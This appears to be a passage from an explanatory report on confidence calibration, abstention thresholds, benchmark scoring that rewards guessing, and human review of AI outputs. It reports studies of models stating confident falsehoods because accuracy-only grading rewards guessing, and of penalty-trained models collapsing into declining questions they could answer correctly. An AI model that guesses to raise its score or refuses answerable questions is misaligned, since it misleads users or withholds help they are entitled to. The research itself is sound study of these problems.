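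To choose the temperature T, developers run the finished network on labelled cases that they kept out of training. For each candidate value, they add up −log(probability given to the correct answer) over the cases, and they keep the value with the lowest total. This sum penalises confident mistakes heavily, so an overconfident network ends up with a temperature above 1. *Unsupervised Temperature Scaling* (2019) notes that a small labelled set is enough because the method fits only one number.

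However, a single temperature can't do much to improve resolution. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports fitted temperatures mostly between 5 and 10, which lowered ECE by pulling all confidence scores towards the average accuracy but didn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Guo and colleagues also assume that the labelled cases come from the same population as later inputs, so if a clinic with a different prevalence adopts the system, its developers have to recalibrate it.

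### Getting confidence scores from language models

An image classifier produces a probability for each possible answer in normal operation. A language model writes free text, and researchers have several ways to derive a confidence score for that text.

One way to score a model's confidence is to use token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. Multiplying or averaging these gives a score for the whole answer, if the model's provider makes them available. The result depends heavily on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) computed token probabilities for fixed answers from five open models on four question sets, placing each answer in different contexts. After the bare question, token probabilities had an average AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.70 for the confidence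 that the models stated in words. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the average for token probabilities was 0.76. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the better method clearly changed with the context. A finding that one method beats the other may therefore reflect only the choice of prompt.

Any model can be asked to state its confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some had answers that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer,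 while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. The scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration, so the ranking does not isolate how well each model judges its own answers.

The confidence a model reports depends on how it is asked. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models to give their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, to pick one of five verbal labels, and to choose between answering and passing. The rank correlations between the three measures ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. When passing was allowed, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering has a higher expected score than passing when a model is more than two-thirds sure. Yet the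 models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had given a confidence of 90 or higher.

Researchers can also sample several answers to the same question and measure how well the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this by grouping answers by meaning, so that different wordings of the same answer count as agreement. Ghosh and colleagues compared agreement among ten samples, the model's stated confidence, and a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The table covers the 842 questions for which they had all three measures.

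| Source of the confidence score | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE but the worst Brier score. The models were right on only 28% of these questions, and after calibration their stated confidence mostly stayed close to that rate, much like a system that gives 90% confidence to every answer. Agreement between repeated answers was less well calibrated but had twice the resolution. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times still gets the highest possible score for agreement.

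A fourth approach is self-checking, in which the model reads its own answer and judges whether it is true. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared this with using the average token probability of the chosen answer. It tested five small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge (difficult science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Qwen-7B benefited most. When it answered only the 80% of questions it was surest of, using self-checking instead of token probability cut its error rate from 36.9% to 27.1% on ARC-Challenge but only from 44.4% to 39.5% on TruthfulQA.

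Two of the other models did worse on TruthfulQA with self-checking. For TinyLlama, the AUC fell from 0.56 to 0.36, which means that wrong answers usually got more confidence than right ones. Phalod suggests that a model may notice a slip in its reasoning but not a falsehood it has learned, though the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to establish this. For Qwen-7B, adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of averaging them also did better at the same coverage, with error rates of 23.5% and 37.5%, and needed no second pass through the model. Some of that gain may come from better answers, since the two scoring rules can choose different options.

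Training can improve a model's self-assessment, but how often the model claims to know the answer is a poor guide to whether its self-assessment has improved. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or hand it to a stronger model. One version of Qwen3-4B, which learned from a teacher model's explanations, chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics problems and was able to solve 81.8%. Although these rates nearly match, only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, fewer than if it had attempted every problem. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions, raised the share of correct decisions to 87.8%.

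Most of these comparisons used models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. The best method varied with the model, task and prompt, so a developer has to test a confidence score on the task the system will use it for.

### When abstaining costs less than answering

C. K. Chow published the basic rule for abstention in 1970. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention d. If the system's confidence q is calibrated, answering has an expected cost of 1 − q, because the answer is wrong with that probability. Abstaining costs d whatever the right answer is. Answering is at least as good when 1 − q ≤ d, which rearranges to:

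q ≥ 1 − d

If an abstention does a tenth as much harm as an error, the system should answer when its confidence is at least 90%. With the calibrated scores from the example, it would answer the 800 cases in the two groups with the highest confidence. Counting each error as 1 unit of harm, the errors would add 16 units and the 200 abstentions 20, for a total of 36, compared with 100 for answering everything. With the overconfident scores, the system would also answer the group to which it wrongly gives 90%, and the total would be 56. If it gave every answer 90% confidence, it could only answer everything or nothing, and the total would be 100 either way.

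Under the rule, a confidence score only has to be accurate enough to put a case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if d is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

The melanoma screener needs two thresholds because its errors do unequal harm. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a miss does 50, and passing a photograph to a specialist does 0.5. If p is the probability of melanoma, clearing the person does 50p units of harm on average, which is no more than 0.5 when p is at most 1%. Raising an alarm does 1 − p units on average, which is no more than 0.5 when p is at least 50%. Between 1% and 50%, passing the photograph on does the least harm on average.

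Someone has to estimate d, which should include the specialist's time, the delay and the chance that the specialist is wrong too. A benchmark that marks abstentions as errors effectively sets d to 1, so abstaining can never raise a system's score.

### Coverage and selective risk

When nobody can quantify how bad an abstention is, evaluators can show the whole trade-off between coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of cases that a system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The table gives both for the invented system with calibrated scores.

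| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Errors among the answers | Selective risk | Errors withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40% | 4 | 1.0% | 96 |
| 97% | 80% | 16 | 2.0% | 84 |
| 70% | 90% | 46 | 5.1% | 54 |
| 46% | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | 0 |

If the system answers only the 800 of 1,000 cases in which it is most confident, the error rate among its answers falls from 10% to 2%. The 200 withheld answers include 84 errors and 116 correct answers, so more than half of the abstentions are unnecessary. Withholding 200 answers at random would remove only about 20 errors and leave the error rate at about 10%.

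Abstention methods must be compared at the same coverage, which is the share of questions a model answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Across all questions, the first gives wrong answers to 0.05% and the second to 8%, but the first gives right answers to only 4.95%, against 72% for the second. These figures don't show which model is better at recognising its errors, because the second might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of questions where it is most confident.

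Even at equal coverage, one method can have a lower selective risk for two reasons: its model gives better answers, or it chooses better which ones to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula:

selective risk = r/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

Here c is the coverage and r is the original model's error rate without abstention. A is the net share of given answers that the method has corrected, and D is the share of withheld cases that the original model would have got wrong. The invented system only withholds answers, so A is 0. With r = 0.1, c = 0.8 and D = 84/200, the formula gives 0.125 − 0.105, or 2%.

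Zhang and colleagues used the formula to examine TruthRL, a method that trains a language model to abstain from some questions. They compared it with withholding the original model's answers when a confidence score fell below a threshold. On average over three models and three sets of factual questions, the original model got 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained wrong. At the same coverage, the figure was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy and 59.5% for one on average token log-probability. TruthRL's advantage over the semantic-entropy threshold therefore came from better answers rather than better abstention.

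The researchers then trained the models for accuracy alone and added a threshold on a probe's confidence score. At equal coverage, this method's selective risk was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. It also lets a developer change coverage by moving the threshold, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining usually changed its coverage by less than five points.

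### Certifying a threshold

The 2% selective risk in the example is an estimate from 800 answers, and keeping the best of many thresholds inflates the apparent performance, as keeping the best of 20 screeners does. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set out a procedure that allows for both problems:

1. Fix the system, the confidence score, the highest acceptable selective risk α, and a list of K candidate thresholds.
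2. Collect labelled cases that played no part in the first step, drawn at random from the population on which people will use the system.
3. For each threshold, count the answers and the errors among them. Compute an upper bound on the true selective risk, by a method that gives too low a bound with a probability of at most δ/K.
4. Keep the threshold that answers the most cases among those whose bound is no higher than α. If there is none, certify nothing.

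Dividing δ by K corrects for trying many thresholds. Each of the K bounds fails with probability at most δ/K, so the probability that at least one fails is at most δ.

Suppose the 1,000 photographs are such a sample, the target α is 6%, δ is 10%, and the candidates are the four thresholds in the table. Each bound may then fail with probability 2.5%. At the 70% threshold, the measured selective risk of 5.1% meets the target, but the upper bound is about 6.8%, so the developer cannot certify that threshold. At the 97% threshold, the bound is about 3.2%, so the developer can certify it. These bounds come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact probability of each possible number of errors. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that Dong and Shinnou also allow, gives a bound of 6.8% even at the 97% threshold, so a developer using it could not certify any of the four thresholds.

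With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled sample, the procedure either certifies nothing or returns a threshold whose true selective risk is at most α. This does not guarantee that each answer has at least a 94% chance of being right, that every batch of 100 answers contains at most six errors, or that the risk is at most α within any particular group of patients.

Without the correction, the guarantee can fail. Dong and Shinnou's pseudocode tests every threshold at δ instead of δ/K, so a developer who copied it would not get the guarantee in their theorem. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a standard method that chooses among 100 thresholds without this correction. With Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 11% of trials, although δ was 5%.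 They attribute this to the small calibration sample of about 586 questions. The missing correction and chance variation in the test sets are also likely causes.

The procedure is closely related to conformal prediction, which also uses held-out labelled cases and makes no assumption about how good the confidence score is. The usual conformal method returns a set of answers, such as "melanoma or harmless mole", and guarantees that the set contains the right answer in at least, say, 90% of all cases. Writers on conformal prediction call this percentage "coverage", which is a different use of the word. With a certified threshold, the system gives one answer or none, and the guarantee covers only the cases it answers. Salem and colleagues call their version of the procedure conformal risk control.

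A valid procedure may still fail to produce a certificate if the labelled sample is too small. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many answered cases a developer needs for an 80% chance of obtaining a certificate, with a target of 90% correct among the answers and a δ of 5%. If the true error rate is 5%, one certificate requires 179 cases. Fifty separate certificates, such as one for each of 50 kinds of request, require 450 cases each. If the true error rate is 9%, just under the 10% limit, each of the fifty requires 13,407 cases.

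They also measured coverage, the share of cases a model can still answer, under such certificates. A skin-lesion classifier with 86% accuracy could answer every case when the target was 80% correct, but only 52% of cases when the target was 90%. The images came from DermaMNIST, so leakage between training and test images may have inflated these figures. For a language model choosing which software tool to call, coverage fell from 79% at the 80% target to 17% at the 90% target.

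### When the certificate no longer applies

A certificate holds only for the population the labelled cases came from. Priye and colleagues tested two kinds of change on models that sort users' requests into categories, again with a target of 90% correct among the answers given. One raised the share of requests that fit no category to 30%, changing the prevalence. The other turned some of the models' confident, correct answers into errors, changing the relation between inputs and right answers.

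| Change | Response | Correct among the answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests fit no category | Keep the old threshold | 75.3% | not given |
| 30% of requests fit no category | Reweight with the true shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests fit no category | Reweight with estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Right answers change, severity 5% | Certify again with new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
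| Right answers change, severity 10% | Certify again with new labels | nothing certified | 0% |

Reweighting corrected for the change in prevalence only when it used the true shares, which a deployer would rarely know, and even then it greatly reduced coverage. With estimated shares, the system fell short of its target. Reweighting cannot help when the right answers change but the inputs look the same, because the inputs then contain no sign of the change. New labels can help in that case, but they reduce coverage by about half. Nothing passed at a severity of 10%, which is unsurprising because the change affected the most confident answers, and a stricter threshold would keep those.

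Nothing in the old certificate shows when it is no longer valid. Priye and colleagues added a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic, but it detected a milder change of 2.5% in the right answers only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes.

### Who goes without an answer

Abstention can also affect some groups more than others. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 invented photographs come from phones and 750 from clinic cameras, and that the system withholds 150 answers for phone photographs and 50 for clinic photographs. Overall coverage is still 80%, but it is 40% for phone users and 93% for clinic patients. If the 16 remaining errors are split equally between the two groups, selective risk is 8% for phone users and 1.1% for clinic patients.

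*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that uncertainty tends to concentrate in groups with little training data, so abstention can widen the accuracy gap between groups. It can also lower accuracy for the groups that were already worst off if the system is confidently wrong about them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes changing the rule so that a system abstains only when the data contain enough evidence against both possible answers, which is meant to keep a group from losing service merely because it is small.

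Certifying each group separately protects against a high error rate in any one group, but it considerably reduces coverage, the share of questions answered. Salem and colleagues found that a single threshold exceeded the 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups shifted. They then certified easy, medium and hard science questions separately. In tests without such a shift, no trial with Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B exceeded the limit, but coverage fell to 48% for both models, from 85% and 70% respectively. Only about 2% of the answers given were wrong, far below the permitted 10%, so the method withheld many more answers than the target required.

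An organisation can also misuse abstention. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could cite uncertainty to turn away people it would rather not serve. Publishing coverage and selective risk for each group would make this easier to detect, since overall figures can hide it.

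## How scoring rules make language models guess or admit ignorance

Withholding doubtful answers can protect users, but it lowers a language model's score on any test that gives no credit for "I don't know". Developers who compare models by such scores will tend to prefer the ones that guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this is a main reason models still confidently state falsehoods. In 2026, *Nature* published a revised version with new experiments, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their argument has two steps, one about how models learn and one about how people grade them.

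### Facts that the training text rarely states

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this makes some false statements likely even if the text contains no errors. Pretrained models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they have no pattern from which to work out a birthday that the text never gave.

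Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is close to the chance that the next item from the same source will be new. So about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates the text will make such statements about as often as people do, but each will have only a 1 in 365 chance of giving the right date, so the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts corrections that shrink as the text grows. With 100 million training examples, the corrections for birthdays come to about two percentage points, plus an allowance for poor calibration.

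This result applies to models straight after pretraining. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict ordinary text badly, so pretraining does not produce one. Later training can teach a model to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues do not consider these errors inevitable. Errors also have causes other than rarity. Models have often invented references to publications, although real publications usually get several mentions, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models store such facts poorly.

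### Why guessing wins under ordinary grading

Developers try to remove these errors after pretraining, and they judge the results mostly by accuracy. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Even when a model is unsure, at least one of the plausible answers must be right. Their probabilities of being right therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while "I don't know" always scores zero. This is true however much the model knows and whether or not it can search the web. For example, guessing a stranger's birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365.

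The hypothetical system that names skin conditions scores 900 points if it answers all 1,000 cases. If it withholds its 200 most doubtful answers, it scores only 784, even though the error rate among the answers it gives falls from 10% to 2%.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (hard science questions), SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions in many fields). The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets a 5 or 6.

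The survey covers only ten hand-picked benchmarks, so it cannot show how most tests work, and its leaderboards date from mid-2025. In some of the ten, such as a test of following formatting instructions, abstaining makes little sense. But Google and OpenAI have quoted scores from many of these benchmarks when presenting new models, so the survey is reasonable evidence about the scores that developers care about.

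OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the preprint, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues later ran a similar comparison in which GPT-5-mini was also less accurate than o4-mini (16.0% against 20.6%). When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%), so its earlier score was lower because it had abstained.

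### Stating the penalty in the question

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point and "I don't know" 0, and let a wrong answer cost t / (1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the evaluator chooses. If an answer is right with probability p:

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero when p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t, where p is the model's confidence and t is the threshold. This condition is Chow's rule with the penalty for abstaining set at 1 − t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

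| Confidence | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the hypothetical system scores 600 if it answers every case and 736 if it answers only the 800 it is most confident about, so it now scores higher by leaving the others unanswered.

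Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school and university entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, an approach they call an "open rubric". If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no imperfect model can do best under every penalty. Stating it allows a single policy to be best under any penalty, because the model can answer whenever its confidence exceeds the threshold set by the stated penalty.

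They tested this in February 2026 with four leading models and all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple check to reduce false answers, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they do not. When prompted to always guess, the model picks the better of the two answers instead. Each cell below gives the result without the check and then with it. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

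| | Right, no rubric | Wrong, no rubric | Right, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% |

Without a rubric, the check removed many wrong answers but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, the check raised all four models' scores at every penalty from 0 to 9.

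Part of this follows from the design, since the check no longer abstains when wrong answers carry no penalty. The check also helps when the question does not mention the penalty. With a hidden penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. The penalty therefore removes much of the incentive to guess, and stating it lets the same system do well on plain accuracy too. Stating the penalty also helped models without the check, most of all Grok 4, whose score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

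### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, launched the widely quoted benchmark *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025. It already penalises wrong answers. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one and an abstention scores zero, with the net score on a scale from −100 to 100. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, which Kalai and colleagues consider arguably better than no penalty but not right for every use.

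The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is:

(1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Two invented models show the difference, assuming that neither gives partial answers.

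| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 10.5% | 6% |
| Wrong answers, out of answers given | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Net score | 68.5 | 34 |

Model A has five times model B's hallucination rate but gives less than twice as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answers, model A gets a slightly higher share right.

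In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of *AA-Omniscience*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with those from the earlier version. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on version 1.1 at its maximum effort setting, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The gap means that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon (at medium effort) and Gemini 4 Argon (at high effort) have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. A model that knows very little can still have a low rate if it declines to answer what it does not know, and one that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

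The firm publishes some of its questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models had memorised the published ones.

### Whether models act on a stated penalty

The SimpleQA experiments show which system would rank higher on a scoreboard, but not whether developers would change their models in response or whether ordinary users would notice. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model might learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing otherwise.

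The evidence is mixed on whether models abstain more when the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, the four models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that several leading models almost never abstained, even when extreme penalties made frequent abstention the best policy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an intermediate result for Gemma 3 27B, which based its decisions on both its confidence and the stated threshold but gave its confidence too little weight. A one-percentage-point rise in confidence offset only a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

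The wording of the prompt may explain some of the disagreement. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models with Kalai and colleagues' rubric. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Yet with that line, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at 90% than at 50%. A model can therefore abstain often without adjusting to the penalty for wrong answers.

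Poor self-knowledge does not fully explain this, because the models' decisions still barely depended on the threshold when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be right. Training did not reliably fix the problem either. One model trained with thresholds of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient 30%. None of Moon's models had more than 32 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 may respond better.

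### Training with a reward for abstaining

Developers can also build the penalty into training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, report an early experiment that trained Qwen3-14B with two different rewards. One gave a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, while the other penalised wrong answers according to a threshold in the prompt. Both versions were then graded with penalties for wrong answers, on a scale where never answering scores zero. On trivia questions, the version trained with penalties scored 0.03 and the other −0.13. This supports the claim that right-or-nothing rewards produce guessing, though the higher-scoring version had been trained with the kind of penalties used in the grading.

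Penalties can also make a model stop answering questions it could get right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a small Qwen model on easy and hard questions. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94–97% of them right.

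Che and colleagues trace this collapse to the hard questions. If answering loses points on average, training makes the model less likely to answer, even on easy questions, because the same parameters govern all of them. Once the model almost never answers, it gets too few rewards for right answers to reverse the trend. Developers usually add a term that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, but that term weakens at the same time. A larger model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 steps. The researchers chose a mixture of questions in which answering everything would lose points, so the result shows that collapse is possible but doesn't show how common it is. *KARL* (2026) also reports that, with fixed rewards, models abstained too much early on and collapsed irreversibly.

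A common training method can cancel the effect of raising the penalty for wrong answers. It compares several attempts at the same question and rescales their rewards. If only one attempt gives an answer and the others admit ignorance, the rescaled reward for that answer has the same size whatever the penalty was. A penalty of 4.5, which should make the model answer only when it is at least 82% confident, then works like a penalty of 1, which requires only 50%.

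Che and colleagues propose keeping abstention out of training. Their model answers every question and produces a confidence score. Training rewards right answers and accurate confidence, and the developer applies a threshold to that score only after release. With the same mixture of questions, this raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

Terven and colleagues also had more success when they left Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a second model to estimate whether each of its answers was right. Compared with a filter based on the original model's calibrated confidence, this raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, it beat the filter but still scored lower than never answering would have. Moon, too, found that a threshold calibrated on one set of questions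 can fail on another.

### The cost in right answers

A model that abstains more also gives fewer right answers. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, measured this with questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, and they varied the reward for "I don't know". The table gives their results for Qwen-3-4B.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
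|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 27% | 7% |
| −0.5 | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 0 | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 48% | 10% | 41% |

With a reward of 0.3, the model gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than before training, but also about 17 fewer right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. A smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, stopped answering altogether at the same reward. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

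A check on a model's answers can remove many more wrong answers than right ones. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues' check removed about 30 of GPT-5's wrong answers per 100 questions and only 7 right ones. But it needs three calls to the model for each question, which makes it slower and more expensive.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a score with only three outcomes (right, wrong and no answer) does not capture other ways a model can respond when it is unsure. A model that is unsure of a birthday could say "sometime in autumn", give a date and call it a guess, or ask which person the user means. These replies may help the user more than "I don't know".

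## Whether human review catches wrong outputs

A system that withholds a doubtful answer often passes the case to a person. Many organisations also have people check the answers it does give, hoping to catch the wrong ones. The final decisions can be more or less accurate than the system's outputs, and a test of the system alone does not show which.

Suppose doctors at the invented clinics check the 585 people whom the melanoma screener flags. They confirm 95% of the real melanomas and dismiss 95% of the false alarms. False alarms fall from 495 to about 25, but missed melanomas rise from 10 to 14 or 15 because the doctors wrongly dismiss four or five real cases. They cannot find the ten that the screener missed because they don't check the people it cleared.

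The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming the doctors would be equally accurate on everyone else. The last column leaves out the cost of the doctors' time.

| | Photographs doctors read | Melanomas missed | False alarms | Total cost, miss = 50 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener alone | 0 | 10 | 495 | 995 |
| Doctors check the alarms | 585 | 14.5 | 25 | 750 |
| Doctors read everything, and either can raise an alarm | 10,000 | 0.5 | 965 | 990 |
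| Doctors alone | 10,000 | 5 | 495 | 745 |

If doctors check only the photographs the screener flags, they read 6% of the photographs, and errors do about as much harm as when doctors read every photograph without the screener. But if a miss were more than about 104 times as harmful as a false alarm, the clinics would do less harm by leaving the flagged photographs unchecked.

### When a second look helps

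The table assumes that the doctors' errors are unrelated to the screener's. If both mistook the same harmless moles for melanomas, the doctors would clear none of the 495 false alarms. If the five melanomas that the doctors miss were all among the ten that the screener misses, having the doctors read every photograph would leave five misses instead of an average of 0.5.

In mammography, people and AI systems seem to miss different cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The system detected 25% of the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has found nothing.

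Statistically combining independent human and AI judgements has a well-documented benefit, according to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). Reviewers who see the system's output first no longer judge independently. The ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, avoided this by hiding the AI result from the radiologists. A mammogram with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it, and this approach worked better than conventional reading.

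The value of review also depends on how often the system is wrong. Let a be its accuracy, c the share of its wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and s the share of its right outputs that they change to wrong ones:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × s

Reviewers who correct half the errors of a 95% accurate system raise its accuracy only if they wrongly change fewer than 2.6% of its correct outputs. For a 99% accurate system, the limit is 0.5%. Checking the melanoma screener's alarms works well because 85% of them are wrong. Only about 0.1% of the cases it clears are melanomas, so doctors who also checked those cases would find nine or ten more melanomas but raise about 470 more false alarms.

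People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear, as the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Having AI remove half of all mammograms from the pile people read would help little, because cancer prevalence among the rest would rise only from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

Reading the 9,415 photographs that the screener cleared would also take about 100 hours, at 39 seconds each. That was the average reading time for mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal in a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025).

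### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them.

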